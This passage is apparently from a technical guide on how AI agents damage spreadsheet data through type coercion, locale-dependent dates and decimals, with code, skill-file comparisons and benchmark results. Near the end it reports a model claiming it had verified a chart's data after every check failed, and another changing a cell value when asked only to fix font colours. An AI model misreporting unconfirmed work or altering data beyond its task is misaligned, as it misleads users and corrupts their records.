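| openpyxl | text | text | text | text |
| XlsxWriter, default settings | text | text | text | text |
| XlsxWriter with `strings_to_numbers` | 2134 | text | 2.31E+19 | number, digits lost |
| pandas `to_excel` | text? | text? | text? | text? |
| Hermes CSV script | unknown | text | unknown | unknown |
| Office.js `values`, General format | 2134 | date? | 2.31E+19? | number, digits lost? |
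| Office.js `values`, Text format first | text | text? | text? | text? |
| Office.js `valuesAsJson` | text? | text? | text? | text? |
| Google Sheets, `RAW` | text | text | text | text |
| Google Sheets, `USER_ENTERED` | 2134? | date? | 2.31E+19? | number, digits lost? |
| Google `updateCells` with `stringValue` | text | text | text | text |
| Google `update_values` | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
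| CSV file opened in Excel | 2134 | date | 2.31E+19 | number ending in 000 |

The second table covers values sent as numbers. It omits SEPT2, which has no numeric form, and CSV files, which don't record types.

| Method | Postal code | Clone identifier | Account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpyxl | 2134 | 2.31E+19 | all digits in the file, changed when Excel opens it? |
| XlsxWriter | 2134 | 2.31E+19 | digits lost |
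| pandas `to_excel` | 2134? | 2.31E+19? | digits lost? |
| Office.js `values` | 2134 | 2.31E+19 | changed by JavaScript before Excel receives it |
| Google `updateCells` with `numberValue` | 2134 | 2.31E+19 | digits lost |

No write method can preserve an identifier that is passed to it as a number. Without quotation marks, the postal code 02134 is a syntax error in Python. JavaScript's older, non-strict mode reads it as octal (base 8), so an add-in script that leaves out the quotation marks could write 1116 to the cell.

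### Amounts stored as text

An agent that sends everything as text makes the opposite mistake, because it stores amounts as text and Excel's SUM function skips them. Someone will probably notice a total of zero, but a column with only some amounts stored as text is more dangerous. If three cells hold the number 100, the text "250" and the number 75, SUM returns 175 instead of 425. The average is 87.5 instead of about 141.67, because Excel also leaves the text cell out of the count.

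Excel converts text to numbers when a formula adds cells with `+`, so `=F2+F3+F4` gives the correct 425 while `=SUM(F2:F4)` gives 175. A user who tests the sheet with the first formula might miss the error.

Excel can show the green triangle both on a postal code that should be text and on an amount that should be a number, so the triangle doesn't show which cells have the wrong type.

### Choosing a method

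The best method lets the agent state the type of each value. For a new workbook, the agent can use a library such as openpyxl or XlsxWriter, writing identifiers as strings in Text-formatted cells and amounts as numbers. In Google Sheets, it can use `updateCells`, or `RAW` with a tool that accepts both strings and numbers.

In an open Excel workbook, the agent should apply the Text format to the identifier columns before it writes to them. The amounts can go into the other columns as JavaScript numbers, which don't need parsing.

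If a tool doesn't document how it treats strings, the agent should first write the test record's four identifiers to spare cells. Testing only 02134 isn't enough, because a tool that protects leading zeros may still convert SEPT2 to a date. If any of the four changes, the agent needs another method for that identifier's column, even if the tool works well for the rest of the table.

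## Writing dates and decimals for the workbook's locale

The four identifiers in the test record should stay text, but the date 03/04/2026 and the amount 1.234 have to become a real date and number before anyone can calculate with them. Their meaning depends on the locale of whoever made the file, which may differ from the workbook's locale.

### Which locale applies at each step

A CSV file follows the conventions of the program that exported it but doesn't record them. Code that reads the file applies its own settings. For example, pandas treats the period as the decimal separator by default, even on a German computer.

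Desktop Excel normally takes its separators and date order from the operating system, but a user can set different separators in Excel. Microsoft's *Excel.Application class* documents `decimalSeparator` and `thousandsSeparator`, which give an add-in the separators Excel uses, and `useSystemSeparators`, which shows whether they come from the system. Microsoft's *Excel.DatetimeFormatInfo class* provides the system's short date pattern, which contains the order of day and month. An agent should check both the separators and the date pattern, because someone may use a decimal comma in Excel on a computer with American dates.

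In Excel for the web, organisation accounts use the regional settings of the SharePoint site that hosts the workbook by default. Microsoft's *Change regional format settings in Excel for the web* explains that users can override these settings only for their own view, and that a browser cookie stores the choice. An agent that works in a separate browser session may therefore get different settings from the user in the same workbook.

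A Google spreadsheet has one locale for everyone who works on it. The locale is separate from the display language, so someone with English menus may be typing into a spreadsheet with a German locale. An agent can read the locale with the API method `spreadsheets.get`, which returns a code such as `en_US`.

Excel reads date strings from VBA macros in US format, whatever the user's settings, according to Microsoft's *Globalization and localization of Excel solutions*. On a British computer, 03/04/2026 therefore becomes 3 April if someone types it and 4 March if a macro writes it as a string. Excel treats date strings from add-ins built with Microsoft's Visual Studio tools the same way by default.

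| Step | What sets the convention | How an agent can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | the program or person that made it | the whole column and the file's origin |
| Reading with pandas | arguments in the code | the code itself |
| Typing or opening a CSV in desktop Excel | Excel's separators and the system's date order | `decimalSeparator`, `thousandsSeparator`, short date pattern |
| Typing in Excel for the web | the SharePoint site, or the user's override | Regional Format Settings, under File > Options |
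| String written by a VBA macro | US English | always the same |
| Entry parsing in Google Sheets | the spreadsheet's `locale` property | `spreadsheets.get` |

### The amount 1.234

The number 1.234 is slightly less than one and a quarter under US settings but more than a thousand under German settings, where a comma marks the decimals and a period separates the thousands. About half the world uses a decimal comma, according to *Truke, a web tool to check for and handle excel misidentified gene symbols* (Mallona and Peinado, 2017).

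Suppose an American laboratory sends three weights in kilograms to a colleague in Germany, who opens the file in Excel:

| Text in the file | Value under US settings | Value under German settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.234 | 1.234 | 1234 |
| 2.500 | 2.5 | 2500 |
| 12.750 | 12.75 | 12750 |
| Total | 16.484 | 16484 |

The German total is a thousand times too large. If the cell shows a thousands separator, the total appears as 16.484, which is what the laboratory would expect to see.

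Reading German-formatted numbers under US settings can divide amounts in the thousands by 1,000 while leaving smaller ones unchanged. For example, a German column with the amounts 950, 1.234 and 12.750 adds up to 14,934 euros. Under US settings, 950 stays the same because it has no separator, but the sheet reads the periods in the other two as decimal points, and the total becomes 963.984.

Only numbers with exactly three digits after a single separator can silently change size in this way. Weights, fuel prices and exchange rates often have three decimals, whereas most prices have two. A price such as 12.50 is not a valid German number with a thousands separator, so German Excel treats it as something else.

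### Prices that become dates and decimals that stay text

Under German settings, Excel very probably reads 3.12 as 3 December, because Germans write dates with periods. Microsoft's support articles describe date conversion only for slashes and hyphens, so this is worth testing in a spare cell. If Excel converts the entry in 2026, it stores 46359, and SUM adds that number instead of 3.12.

Because 95 can't be a month, Excel might read a price of 3.95 as March 1995, just as it seems to read 11-53 as November 1953. A price of 13.95 should stay text because there is no month 13 either. A column of ordinary prices could therefore contain both dates from different decades and text that SUM ignores.

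Files from countries with a decimal comma usually separate their fields with semicolons, because the comma is already in use. A German version of the test record might look like this:

`02134;SEPT2;2310009E13;348555896224571969;04.03.2026;1,234`

A reader that expects commas wrongly splits this line after the 1 and puts 234 in a separate field. German Excel normally expects semicolons, so it can put all of a comma-separated file in the first column.

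Setting the right delimiter doesn't convert decimal commas into numbers. In the spreadsheet skill file for its agent Hermes, Nous Research tells the agent to use a semicolon as the delimiter for European files and to expect values like "12,5" to remain strings, which SUM will skip. A German 1.234 in the same column is more dangerous, because a script that relies on Python's `float()` will store it as 1.234 instead of 1234.

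### The date 03/04/2026

The date 03/04/2026 can mean 4 March or 3 April. Excel doesn't warn that the date is ambiguous, so a payment deadline can move by 30 days unnoticed.

A date's day and month can be swapped only if the day is 12 or lower, which is true of 12 days in each of 12 months, or 144 dates a year. In 12 of these, such as 5 May, the day and month are the same number, so swapping them changes nothing. If swapped, the other 132 silently become different valid dates. The remaining 221 dates in a 365-day year cannot be swapped.

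If a file contains 1,000 dates spread evenly over the year and Excel swaps the day and month when reading them, about 362 become wrong dates, 33 stay correct and 605 remain text. A mix of dates and text in the same column is therefore a warning sign. A person may notice it because Excel aligns text to the left and dates to the right by default, and an agent can detect it by counting the cells of each type.

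Only the cells that remained text are undamaged. If an agent notices the mix of text and dates and converts only the text, reading the day first, every cell in the column will be a date, but 362 will still be wrong. The agent needs to convert the whole column again from the source file.

Some date columns can be misread without producing any invalid dates. If a British company dates its invoices on the first of each month, the file contains 01/01/2026, 01/02/2026 and so on up to 01/12/2026. Under US settings, these become the first twelve days of January, and a chart of monthly sales puts the whole year's sales in that month.

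The way someone opens a file can also affect how its dates are read. In *Date parsing error, importing CSV*, a user of the office suite OnlyOffice opened a bank's file directly, and 11 June 2025 became 6 November. The import command in the same program read the date correctly. In *Discrepancy between dates parsed from CVS and XLSX*, a user of SheetJS, a JavaScript library for spreadsheet files, found that the library swapped day and month when it read a CSV file, even after the user specified a day-first format. It read the dates correctly once the user had opened the file in Excel and saved it as a workbook, presumably because the workbook stored the dates as serial numbers, which are unambiguous.

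Two-digit years are also ambiguous. By default, Excel reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999, according to Microsoft's *Change the date system, format, or two-digit year interpretation*. It would therefore read a contract end date of 03/04/31 as a date in 1931. Python's usual date parser reads the same year as 2031, so dates in a script and a spreadsheet can differ by a century.

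### Working out the convention from the whole column

An agent should decide on one convention for a column before converting anything. For amounts, a single informative value can be enough:

| Value in the column | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 12.50 | the period marks decimals |
| 0.875 | the period marks decimals |
| 1.234.567 | the period separates thousands |
| 1.234,56 | the period separates thousands and the comma marks decimals |
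| 1.234 | nothing on its own |

For dates, the agent can try both orders on every value and count the failures:

```python
dates = raw.loc[raw["date"] != "", "date"]
day_first = pd.to_datetime(dates, format="%d/%m/%Y", errors="coerce")
month_first = pd.to_datetime(dates, format="%m/%d/%Y", errors="coerce")
print(day_first.isna().sum(), month_first.isna().sum())
```

Here `errors="coerce"` is safe because the script only counts the missing values and doesn't save them. If the result is 0 and 605, the day comes first. Two zeros mean the column fits both orders. If neither count is zero, the column probably mixes conventions or contains something other than dates.

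A few rows are often enough to show whether the day or the month comes first. Five dates picked at random from a year will include at least one day above 12 about 99 percent of the time. Real files are less helpful because they may cover only the first week of a month.

The test also assumes that all the rows come from the same place. Mallona and Peinado built Truke to restore gene symbols that Excel had turned into dates, and they found that its results on damaged files from many papers changed with the date order they chose. If an agent combines files from several offices, it should determine each file's convention before joining them, because afterwards the rows may no longer show which office they came from.

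### Converting once and writing real values

Once the agent knows the convention, it should convert the column in code. For a German file, the script could look like this:

```python
amount = raw["amount"].str.replace(".", "", regex=False)
amount = amount.str.replace(",", ".", regex=False)
data["amount"] = pd.to_numeric(amount)
data["date"] = pd.to_datetime(raw["date"], format="%d.%m.%Y")
```

The order of the first two lines matters. The first removes the periods, turning 1.234,56 into 1234,56, and the second replaces the comma with a period, giving 1234.56. If the script replaced the comma first, it would produce 1.234.56, and removing the periods would then leave 123456, which is 100 times the correct value. Without these two lines, `to_numeric` would stop with an error at 1.234,56 but would read 1.234 as a little over one instead of 1234.

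The agent can then write the results as a number and a date, and leave their appearance to the number format. With openpyxl, this takes four lines (plus an import of `date` from Python's `datetime` module):

```python
ws["E2"] = date(2026, 3, 4)
ws["E2"].number_format = "yyyy-mm-dd"
ws["F2"] = 1.234
ws["F2"].number_format = "#,##0.000"
```

An .xlsx file always stores 1.234 with a period, but Excel displays it with the reader's decimal separator, so a German user sees 1,234. The date format yyyy-mm-dd displays 4 March 2026 as 2026-03-04, which few people will misread.

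Formatted strings are riskier, particularly in an open Excel workbook, because it is unclear which separators Excel uses to parse strings from an Office.js add-in. Microsoft's *Excel.NumberFormatInfo class* has a sample that takes the text "14,37", replaces the comma with the system's decimal separator and writes the string back. This works only if Excel parses the string by the local convention. But when kapmadusanka wrote the string 101.01 under European settings, the result was 101,01, so Excel had apparently read the period as a decimal point. Microsoft's sample could also fail if the user's separators in Excel differ from the system's.

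Writing a JavaScript number avoids the question:

```javascript
const serial = Date.UTC(2026, 2, 4) / 86400000 + 25569;
const cells = sheet.getRange("E2:F2");
cells.numberFormat = [["yyyy-mm-dd", "0.000"]];
cells.values = [[serial, 1.234]];
await context.sync();
```

JavaScript counts months from zero, so the 2 stands for March. The first line divides by the number of milliseconds in a day and adds 25569, the date serial number of 1 January 1970, where JavaScript's count begins. The result is 46085. `Date.UTC` ignores the computer's time zone, which could otherwise move the date by a day.

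Google Sheets also stores dates as serial numbers, and Google specifies that an agent writes them in the same `numberValue` field as other numbers. The cell needs a date format as well, or it may show 46085:

```json
{"updateCells": {
  "start": {"sheetId": 0, "rowIndex": 1, "columnIndex": 4},
  "rows": [{"values": [
    {"userEnteredValue": {"numberValue": 46085},
     "userEnteredFormat": {"numberFormat":
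       {"type": "DATE", "pattern": "yyyy-mm-dd"}}},
    {"userEnteredValue": {"numberValue": 1.234}}
  ]}],
  "fields": "userEnteredValue,userEnteredFormat.numberFormat"
}}
```

If the agent leaves out the pattern, Google applies the default date format for the spreadsheet's locale. That suits a sheet whose readers all come from one country.

Some tools accept only strings and use `USER_ENTERED`, so Google Sheets parses whatever they send. The agent then has to match the spreadsheet's locale. For example, it should send the decimal 1.234 as "1,234" to a German sheet but as "1.234" to an American one. For dates, "2026-03-04" is the safest string because the order of year, month and day is unambiguous, but the agent should still check that Sheets stored it as a date.

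Changing the spreadsheet's locale to match the file, which Google's MCP server allows, is usually a mistake because it changes the default formats for everyone and may not repair existing data. In *Format problems after batchUpdate of sheet*, a user uploaded a sheet and then set its locale to German through the API. The numbers changed to German formatting, but the dates stayed in US form. Someone replied that the dates were probably text, which Google Sheets doesn't parse again when the locale changes.

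Products from experienced developers have had similar faults. Esri's *In French language machines, the date format in Microsoft Excel is changing* (2022) reports that the mapping company's Office add-in changed dates from day/month/year to month/day/year on French-language computers. Esri fixed the bug in a 2023 release but doesn't explain the cause or say whether the stored dates changed or only their display.

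### Number formats in the user's language

Office.js has two properties for number formats. `numberFormat` takes Excel's standard codes, such as `yyyy-mm-dd`, while `numberFormatLocal` takes the codes in the user's language. In French Excel, the day is `jj` (for *jour*) and the year is `aaaa` (for *année*).

Mixing up local and standard date format codes can cause errors. In *Local date formats reachable via API*, gkosianenko (2025) wanted a custom function (a worksheet function supplied by an add-in) to return dates in the user's own format. Excel gave the add-in the French pattern jj/mm/aaaa, but custom functions accept only the standard codes. Another developer passed the local pattern anyway and saw #VALUE! in the cell after switching to French settings. An agent that always sets `numberFormat` to yyyy-mm-dd avoids this problem.

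Formulas also have an English form and a local form. According to Microsoft, `=SUM(A1, 1.5)` in the `formulas` property corresponds to `=SUMME(A1; 1,5)` in `formulasLocal` on a German computer. An agent should use the English form and write a date inside a formula as `DATE(2026,3,4)`, not as a string.

### Workbooks that count from 1904

A serial number can produce the wrong date if the workbook uses the 1904 date system. The number 46085 means 4 March 2026 in the usual 1900 system but 5 March 2030 in the 1904 system. To get 4 March 2026 in a 1904 workbook, the number must be 44623.

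Each workbook has its own date system setting, even when several are open at once, according to Microsoft's *Differences between the 1900 and the 1904 date system in Excel*. An agent therefore can't infer the setting from the computer. One Microsoft page gives 1900 as the default on Macs since Excel 2011, while another still gives 1904. The second page also swaps the serial numbers for 5 July 2007, which should be 39268 in the 1900 system and 37806 in the 1904 system.

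An agent can tell which date system an open workbook uses by entering `=DATE(2026,3,4)` in a spare cell and reading the stored value, which is 46085 in the 1900 system and 44623 in the 1904 system. In openpyxl, the setting is available as `wb.epoch`, and the library applies it when writing a Python date.

Excel can convert dates when a person copies them between workbooks with different date systems. An add-in that reads serial numbers from one workbook and writes them to another has to convert them itself, by adding 1,462 when moving dates from a 1904 workbook to a 1900 one and subtracting 1,462 in the other direction.

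Google Sheets, as documented in Google's *DateTimeRenderOption*, counts days from 30 December 1899 and correctly leaves out 29 February 1900. Its numbers match Excel's 1900 system from 1 March 1900 onwards, so 4 March 2026 is 46085 in both. Numbers for January and February 1900 differ by one, which matters mainly for historical records.

### When the agent has to ask

If every date in a column has a day of 12 or lower, or every amount looks like 1.234, the column's format is ambiguous, and the agent can look for evidence elsewhere in the file. Semicolons between fields suggest a decimal comma, as does an amount such as 99,50 in another column. A delivery can't come before its order, which may rule out one reading of a date. If a file from October 2026 lists completed payments, 03/12/2026 must mean 12 March, since 3 December is in the future.

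The file's origin is also useful evidence, but weaker. A German bank probably exports numbers in German format, though its software may be set to English. The user's location is weaker still, because people often receive files from abroad. Currency symbols are also weak evidence, because Ireland and Germany both use the euro but write decimals differently.

If the evidence conflicts or is missing, the agent should ask the user before it writes the column. A question about "the locale" may confuse people, but most can answer "Is 03/04/2026 the 3rd of April or the 4th of March?" or "Is 1.234 about one, or more than a thousand?" One answer normally covers the whole column. If nobody is available to answer, the agent can leave the column as text and tell the user that the dates or amounts still need converting.

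## What agents are told about types, and what tests of them show

A language model's training data probably covers how Excel handles leading zeros, but the model may not apply that knowledge when it fills in a customer list. Skill files and product settings can include a reminder.

### Anthropic's spreadsheet skill

Anthropic supplies its xlsx skill file with the Claude apps, so many people use it without installing anything. Simon Willison, who writes about language models, showed that the file was supplied by asking Claude for a zip file of its skills folder, which held instructions for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files.

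A June 2026 copy of Anthropic's xlsx skill has one line that protects identifiers. In it, Anthropic tells the agent to specify data types when reading a workbook with pandas, for example `dtype={'id': str}`. The skill has five rules about colours but none about leading zeros, long numbers or the Text format.

The line about data types comes near the end. The skill's first example of reading a workbook is `pd.read_excel('file.xlsx')`, which lets pandas infer the column types, so an agent that copies it may turn postal codes into numbers. An agent that follows the later example must still recognise that `postal_code` and `account` need the same treatment as `id`. That example also lacks `keep_default_na=False`, so Namibia's country code, NA, would still become a missing value.

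For dates, the skill recommends `parse_dates=['date_column']`, which does not specify whether the day or the month comes first. This is harmless if the cells hold real dates. But if the workbook holds 03/04/2026 as text, pandas reads it as 4 March by default, even in a British file, where it would normally mean 3 April.

In the skill, Anthropic tells agents to store years in financial models as text, so that 2024 doesn't appear as 2,024. A number with the format 0 would look the same and still work in calculations. If the year is text, a lookup for the number 2024 fails, and Excel's MAX function skips the cell.

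The skill's checks after writing mention data types only to explain the #VALUE! error. A postal code stored as 2134 doesn't cause that error unless a formula needs text.

Several versions of the xlsx skill are in circulation, so two agents that both have it may have different instructions. One copy opens with a rule about professional fonts. In a version with a different layout, Anthropic suggests markitdown, a program that converts files to plain text, for a quick look at a sheet, but warns the agent not to plan edits from the output because it has no cell coordinates. The output presumably also doesn't show whether 2134 is a number or a string.

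### Skill files from other developers

Besides warning about decimal commas in its skill file for the agent Hermes, Nous Research lets the agent mark a value as a date by writing `{"value": "2026-01-31", "type": "date"}` in the file that describes a new workbook. It also tells the agent to export the finished data as JSON and compare it with the source values. Because JSON distinguishes text from numbers, this comparison could reveal a lost leading zero if the source values are still intact.

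A community skill, Clawic's *Excel / XLSX*, has the clearest rule for identifiers, recommending that long identifiers, phone numbers, ZIP codes and values with leading zeros be stored as text in most cases. It also warns that Excel cuts numbers after 15 digits, and that scientific notation, unwanted dates and missing zeros are corruption, not cosmetic problems. Another community skill, listed on SkillsMP, also requires text for leading zeros. Its wording overlaps with Clawic's, so the two may have a common origin.

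| Subject | Anthropic (June 2026 copy) | Nous Research | Clawic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading zeros | no rule | no rule | usually store as text |
| Long identifiers | no rule | no rule | usually store as text |
| Dates | parse date columns, no order given | state the type, use year-month-day | warns about the 1900 and 1904 systems |
| Decimal commas | no rule | expect them to stay text | no rule |
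| Reading identifiers | `dtype={'id': str}` | CSV script guesses each cell's type | warns that guessing damages identifiers |
| Check of the result | formula errors | formulas, and data against the source | formula errors and appearance |

Clawic's advice includes no code for setting the Text format or for reading a column as text, so the agent has to work out how to follow the rule. It also doesn't cover JSON numbers in tool calls. None of these developers reports a test of whether agents damage fewer values with the skill than without it.

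### Claude for Excel and Copilot

Anthropic's documentation for Claude for Excel has no guidance on whether identifiers should be text. Users can supply their own guidance in the add-in's Instructions setting, which applies to every conversation in Excel. Anthropic suggests using it for number formats and locale preferences.

Formatting instructions that cover all numbers can make identifiers display incorrectly. One of Anthropic's examples, "format numbers with thousand separators", suits amounts, but it would make a customer number stored as 10482 appear as 10,482. Limiting the instruction to quantities would avoid this.

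Microsoft's *Use skills with Copilot in Excel to complete repeatable tasks* explains that users add a custom skill by putting a file called SKILL.md in a OneDrive folder. The file contains instructions and a description of when Copilot should use them. A rule about identifiers needs a broad description, such as "Use when I ask Copilot to add or change data in a worksheet". If the description mentions only imports, Copilot may not load the rule when it fills a column. Skills work only if the Office display language is English, which excludes many people whose files use decimal commas.

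Microsoft also provides a skill, `@clean-data`, to find and correct data issues, but doesn't list the issues on that page. Excel's error checking can flag a correctly stored postal code as a number stored as text, so trying the skill on a copy of the workbook first would be sensible.

### What MBABench found

The benchmark *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 18 agents on financial modelling tasks from two competitions and a training course. Each agent had to produce a complete workbook, such as one valuing a company that a fund might buy. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then graded the workbook against a reference solution. Its verdicts agreed with 92 percent of 408 judgments by human experts.

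The researchers recorded "numbers stored as text" as a recurring fault of Claude's web version, running Opus 4.6, on harder tasks. They gave one competition task as an example but no count. This fault is the opposite of a lost leading zero, because quantities had become text, which SUM skips.

The cause is unknown. Anthropic's rule about years could produce some text cells, but Yen and colleagues don't say which numbers were affected or whether the agent used the skill. They report that Claude's web version often rebuilt the whole workbook from an uploaded file, even when the task was only to fill in blanks. Rebuilding puts every value through the agent's code, including values the user didn't ask it to change.

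MBABench doesn't measure how common such faults are, because none of the grader's 17 criteria concerns whether a cell holds text or a number. The closest criterion, number notation, covers things like showing negative amounts in parentheses. A number stored as text would lower the score only if it affected something else, such as a total. The detailed notes cover only some of the agents, so the lack of a similar remark about another agent is only weak evidence that it stores types correctly.

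Some other results do bear on type errors. Yen and colleagues ran models in a system they had built, which checked formulas and recalculated the workbook after each change. In more than 1,850 attempts, no finished file contained a formula error such as #REF! or #VALUE!. Yet on one of the easiest tasks, all four models they examined gave a cash balance of $1,275 instead of $1,375. A workbook can therefore pass the kind of check that Anthropic's skill requires and still be wrong.

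The software around a model also made a large difference. The same models scored much higher in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own products than in the researchers' system. These scores measure overall quality, not how well a model handles types, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that handles postal codes well in one product will do so in another.

Models can also send values that don't match a tool's declared types. OLMo 3.1 Instruct, a small open model, often sent a list where the tool required a set of named fields, and the researchers had to add checks to handle it. Such errors are another reason for a server to reject a number where its schema requires a string.

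### What SpreadsheetBench 2 found

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests eight models on 321 business tasks, which average 11.8 worksheets and 593.5 cells to change. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 34.89 percent of the tasks, although it filled an average of 77.2 percent of the required cells correctly. Except in chart tasks, one wrong cell anywhere in the workbook counts as failure, so the completion rate can't be used to tell how many failures came from type conversion.

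The benchmark's error analysis doesn't count type conversion separately either. For the debugging tasks, financial experts put ten kinds of error into workbooks, including double counting, wrong signs and mismatched units, but not numbers turned into text or identifiers turned into dates.

The developers also sorted Opus 4.6's failures into six categories. The category closest to type conversion is "Format/Output Error", which covers both correct values in the wrong format and files the agent failed to produce properly. The two most common categories were inspecting the workbook too little and changing the wrong cells.

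In one debugging task, Opus 4.6 only had to correct font colours, but it changed a cell's value from -0.3 to 0.3. An agent trying to fix how an identifier looks could similarly corrupt the stored value.

Another case shows why users shouldn't rely on an agent's statement that it has checked the result. After drawing a chart, Opus 4.6 tried three times to confirm that all the data was there. Every attempt failed, but it still reported that the file contained all four data series. An agent could make the same kind of unconfirmed claim about having preserved every postal code.

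Both benchmarks consist of financial and business tasks, in which columns of gene symbols or postal codes are presumably rare. Neither these benchmarks nor FinSheet-Bench count converted identifiers or dates, so none of the three shows how often such conversions happen. To measure this, researchers would need files with values like those in the test record, and would have to compare the text and type of each finished cell with the source.

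### What users report

In *Using Claude Cowork with Excel*, a user called tommyguy describes problems from automating several financial workbooks with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks. When Cowork replaces data, it leaves the old formatting, so Excel can show numbers as dates. For example, if Cowork writes the amount 1250 in a column that used to hold dates, Excel may show 3 June 1903.

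This is a display error, unlike the conversion of SEPT2. The cell still holds 1250, and changing the number format makes the amount visible again. But openpyxl returns a date when it reads a number with a date format, so an agent that later reads the cell would get 3 June 1903 instead of 1250. Exporting the sheet to CSV would also save the date instead of the amount.

The user advises telling Cowork to clear all formatting before it writes new data. That fixes the dates but also removes the Text format that protects identifier columns. It is safer to tell the agent which format each column should have.

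According to tommyguy, Claude for Excel has none of Cowork's problems because it works inside Excel. That is plausible for broken charts and cell references, but identifiers may be at greater risk of conversion than with openpyxl, because Anthropic doesn't document whether the add-in formats cells as Text before writing to them.

Reports like this show that a failure can occur, but not how often. People rarely write about workbooks that turn out well, which makes failures look more common than they are. Errors that nobody notices, such as a lost zero, also go unreported, which has the opposite effect.

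The data and the write method determine which edge cases of Excel's type coercion an agent runs into, if any. tianpan.co's *The Real Backend Is a Spreadsheet* makes the stronger claim, without measurements, that an agent working through ten thousand rows runs into all of them at once.

### An instruction for the agent

Since the supplied instructions leave gaps, a user can state the types directly. For the test record, assuming a US file, the instruction could be:

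> The columns postal_code, gene, clone and account hold identifiers. Read them as text, pass them to tools as strings, and write them as text in cells with the Text format. In the date column, the month comes first. Write these values as real dates and display them as yyyy-mm-dd. In the amount column, the period is the decimal separator. Write the amounts as numbers. If a value doesn't fit these rules, stop and ask me. When you finish, compare the stored values with the original file and list every difference.

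An agent that follows it should produce these cells:

| Column | Stored value | Type | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| postal_code | 02134 | text | @ |
| gene | SEPT2 | text | @ |
| clone | 2310009E13 | text | @ |
| account | 348555896224571969 | text | @ |
| date | 46085 | number | yyyy-mm-dd |
| amount | 1.234 | number | 0.000 |

The instruction names the columns because shorter versions allow mistakes. An agent could satisfy "keep the leading zeros" by storing 2134 with the format 00000, and the rule wouldn't protect SEPT2. "Store everything as text" would protect the identifiers but break the total of the amounts.

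In the final comparison, the date and the amount need separate treatment, because 46085 and 03/04/2026 are different strings for the same day.

tommyguy already has Cowork stop whenever a monthly download contains a new stock symbol, so that the user can insert the row by hand. A user could likewise tell an agent to stop and ask when a postal code has an unexpected number of digits.

Column names change from file to file, so a permanent setting needs more general wording. In Claude for Excel's Instructions field, a user could write: "Store postal codes, phone numbers, account numbers and other identifiers as text. Ask me if a date or decimal could be read in two ways." A permanent setting also helps in long sessions. Anthropic says the add-in automatically condenses long conversations, so a rule from the first message might be partly lost.

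A few successful trials don't prove that the instruction works. An agent that damages one file in ten on average would still finish ten files without an error about 35 percent of the time.

### What an instruction cannot fix

An instruction can change what the model writes, but not what other software does with it. If an agent correctly sends "02134" as a string to a Google Sheets tool that always uses `USER_ENTERED`, the sheet will still store 2134. The agent can then only use a different tool or report the problem.

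An instruction to the agent also can't restore a leading zero that a file reader has already removed, or stop the recipient's copy of Excel from converting values in a correct CSV file.

Code is more dependable than a written rule if the user can supply it. Microsoft says custom skills with scripts, reference files or other assets help Copilot produce more predictable results. A script that always writes the same four columns as text doesn't depend on the model following an instruction each time, but it still needs a write method that stores strings unchanged.

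## Checking the written sheet and repairing converted values

An agent can follow every rule about types and still produce a damaged sheet, because the tool it uses may convert the strings it receives. The agent can detect this with a read-back check, in which it reads the stored values from the saved file and compares them with the source text.

### The read-back check

The check has six steps:

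1. Read every column of the source as text and keep that table unchanged.
2. Choose a key column, which identifies each row. Its values must be unique and must not resemble numbers or dates.
3. Write the sheet, save it and open the saved file again.
4. For each row in the sheet, find the source row with the same key. Stop if there is none or if the key has already appeared.
5. Check that each identifier is stored as text and matches the source character by character. Stop at the first mismatch.
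6. Check that no source row is missing from the sheet.

A customer code such as cust_10482 is a good key for matching written rows to source rows, but the account number isn't, because a row with a damaged account number would no longer match. If the source has no suitable column, the agent can add one before writing and delete it after the check. Row position works as a key only if nothing has sorted or filtered the rows.

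In Python, the check could look like this, assuming that both files have a column called `key`:

```python
import pandas as pd
from openpyxl import load_workbook

ids = ["postal_code", "gene", "clone", "account"]
raw = pd.read_csv("customers.csv", dtype=str, keep_default_na=False)
source = {r["key"]: r for r in raw.to_dict("records")}
if len(source) != len(raw):
    raise ValueError("the source has duplicate keys")

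rows = load_workbook("customers.xlsx").active.iter_rows()
names = [cell.value for cell in next(rows)]
for row in rows:
    cells = dict(zip(names, row))
    expected = source.pop(cells["key"].value, None)
    if expected is None:
        raise ValueError(f"row {row[0].row}: unknown or repeated key")
    for name in ids:
        cell = cells[name]
        if cell.value is None and expected[name] == "":
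            continue
        if cell.data_type != "s" or cell.value != expected[name]:
            raise ValueError(f"{cell.coordinate}: {cell.value!r} "
                             f"instead of {expected[name]!r}")
if source:
    raise ValueError(f"{len(source)} source rows are missing")
```

The script removes each source row once it has found a match, so a repeated key causes an error, and any source rows left at the end are the ones missing from the sheet. It compares cell values without first converting them to strings, because conversion could let an account number stored as a number pass. The test for `"s"`, openpyxl's code for text, also catches rarer cases, such as the text #N/A stored as an error.

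The script stops at the first mismatch because the same fault has probably affected the rest of the column. The agent should find the step that caused the fault and rewrite the whole column from the source, rather than correct one cell. If the user wants a list of every difference, the script can collect the messages instead of stopping.

When checking a sheet in Google Sheets, the agent has to request unformatted values. By default, the API returns each value as the sheet displays it, so the number 2134 with the format 00000 comes back as "02134" and passes the check.

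For dates and amounts, the agent can convert the source text again and compare the results with the stored values. This detects a write error but not a wrong assumption about the locale. If the agent reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March both times, the values match even if the author meant 3 April.

### Checks that miss the damage

A screenshot shows only what the cells display. The number 2134 can appear as 02134, and an account number in scientific notation looks the same whether or not its last digits are correct. A screenshot also covers only a few dozen rows of a table that may have thousands.

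Counting rows doesn't detect type coercion either, because coercion changes values without adding or removing rows. For example, the row count stays the same when postal codes lose their leading zeros.

Reading both files with a program that guesses types can hide the damage. With default settings, pandas returns 2134 from both the CSV file and the workbook, whether the workbook cell holds the number 2134 or the text 02134, so the agent reports success even when the leading zero has been lost.

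A comparison inside Excel has similar problems. If the agent pastes the source values into a spare column with the General format, Excel converts them too. Excel also rounds numbers to 15 significant digits before comparing them, as GRID documents, so a formula such as `=D2=H2` can return TRUE for two different account numbers.

### Signs of damage when there is no source

Sometimes the user has no source to compare the workbook with. An agent can then look for signs of conversion, but each sign can also have a harmless explanation.

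| Sign in the column | Possible conversion | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| US postal codes with three or four digits | lost leading zeros | the codes are from another country |
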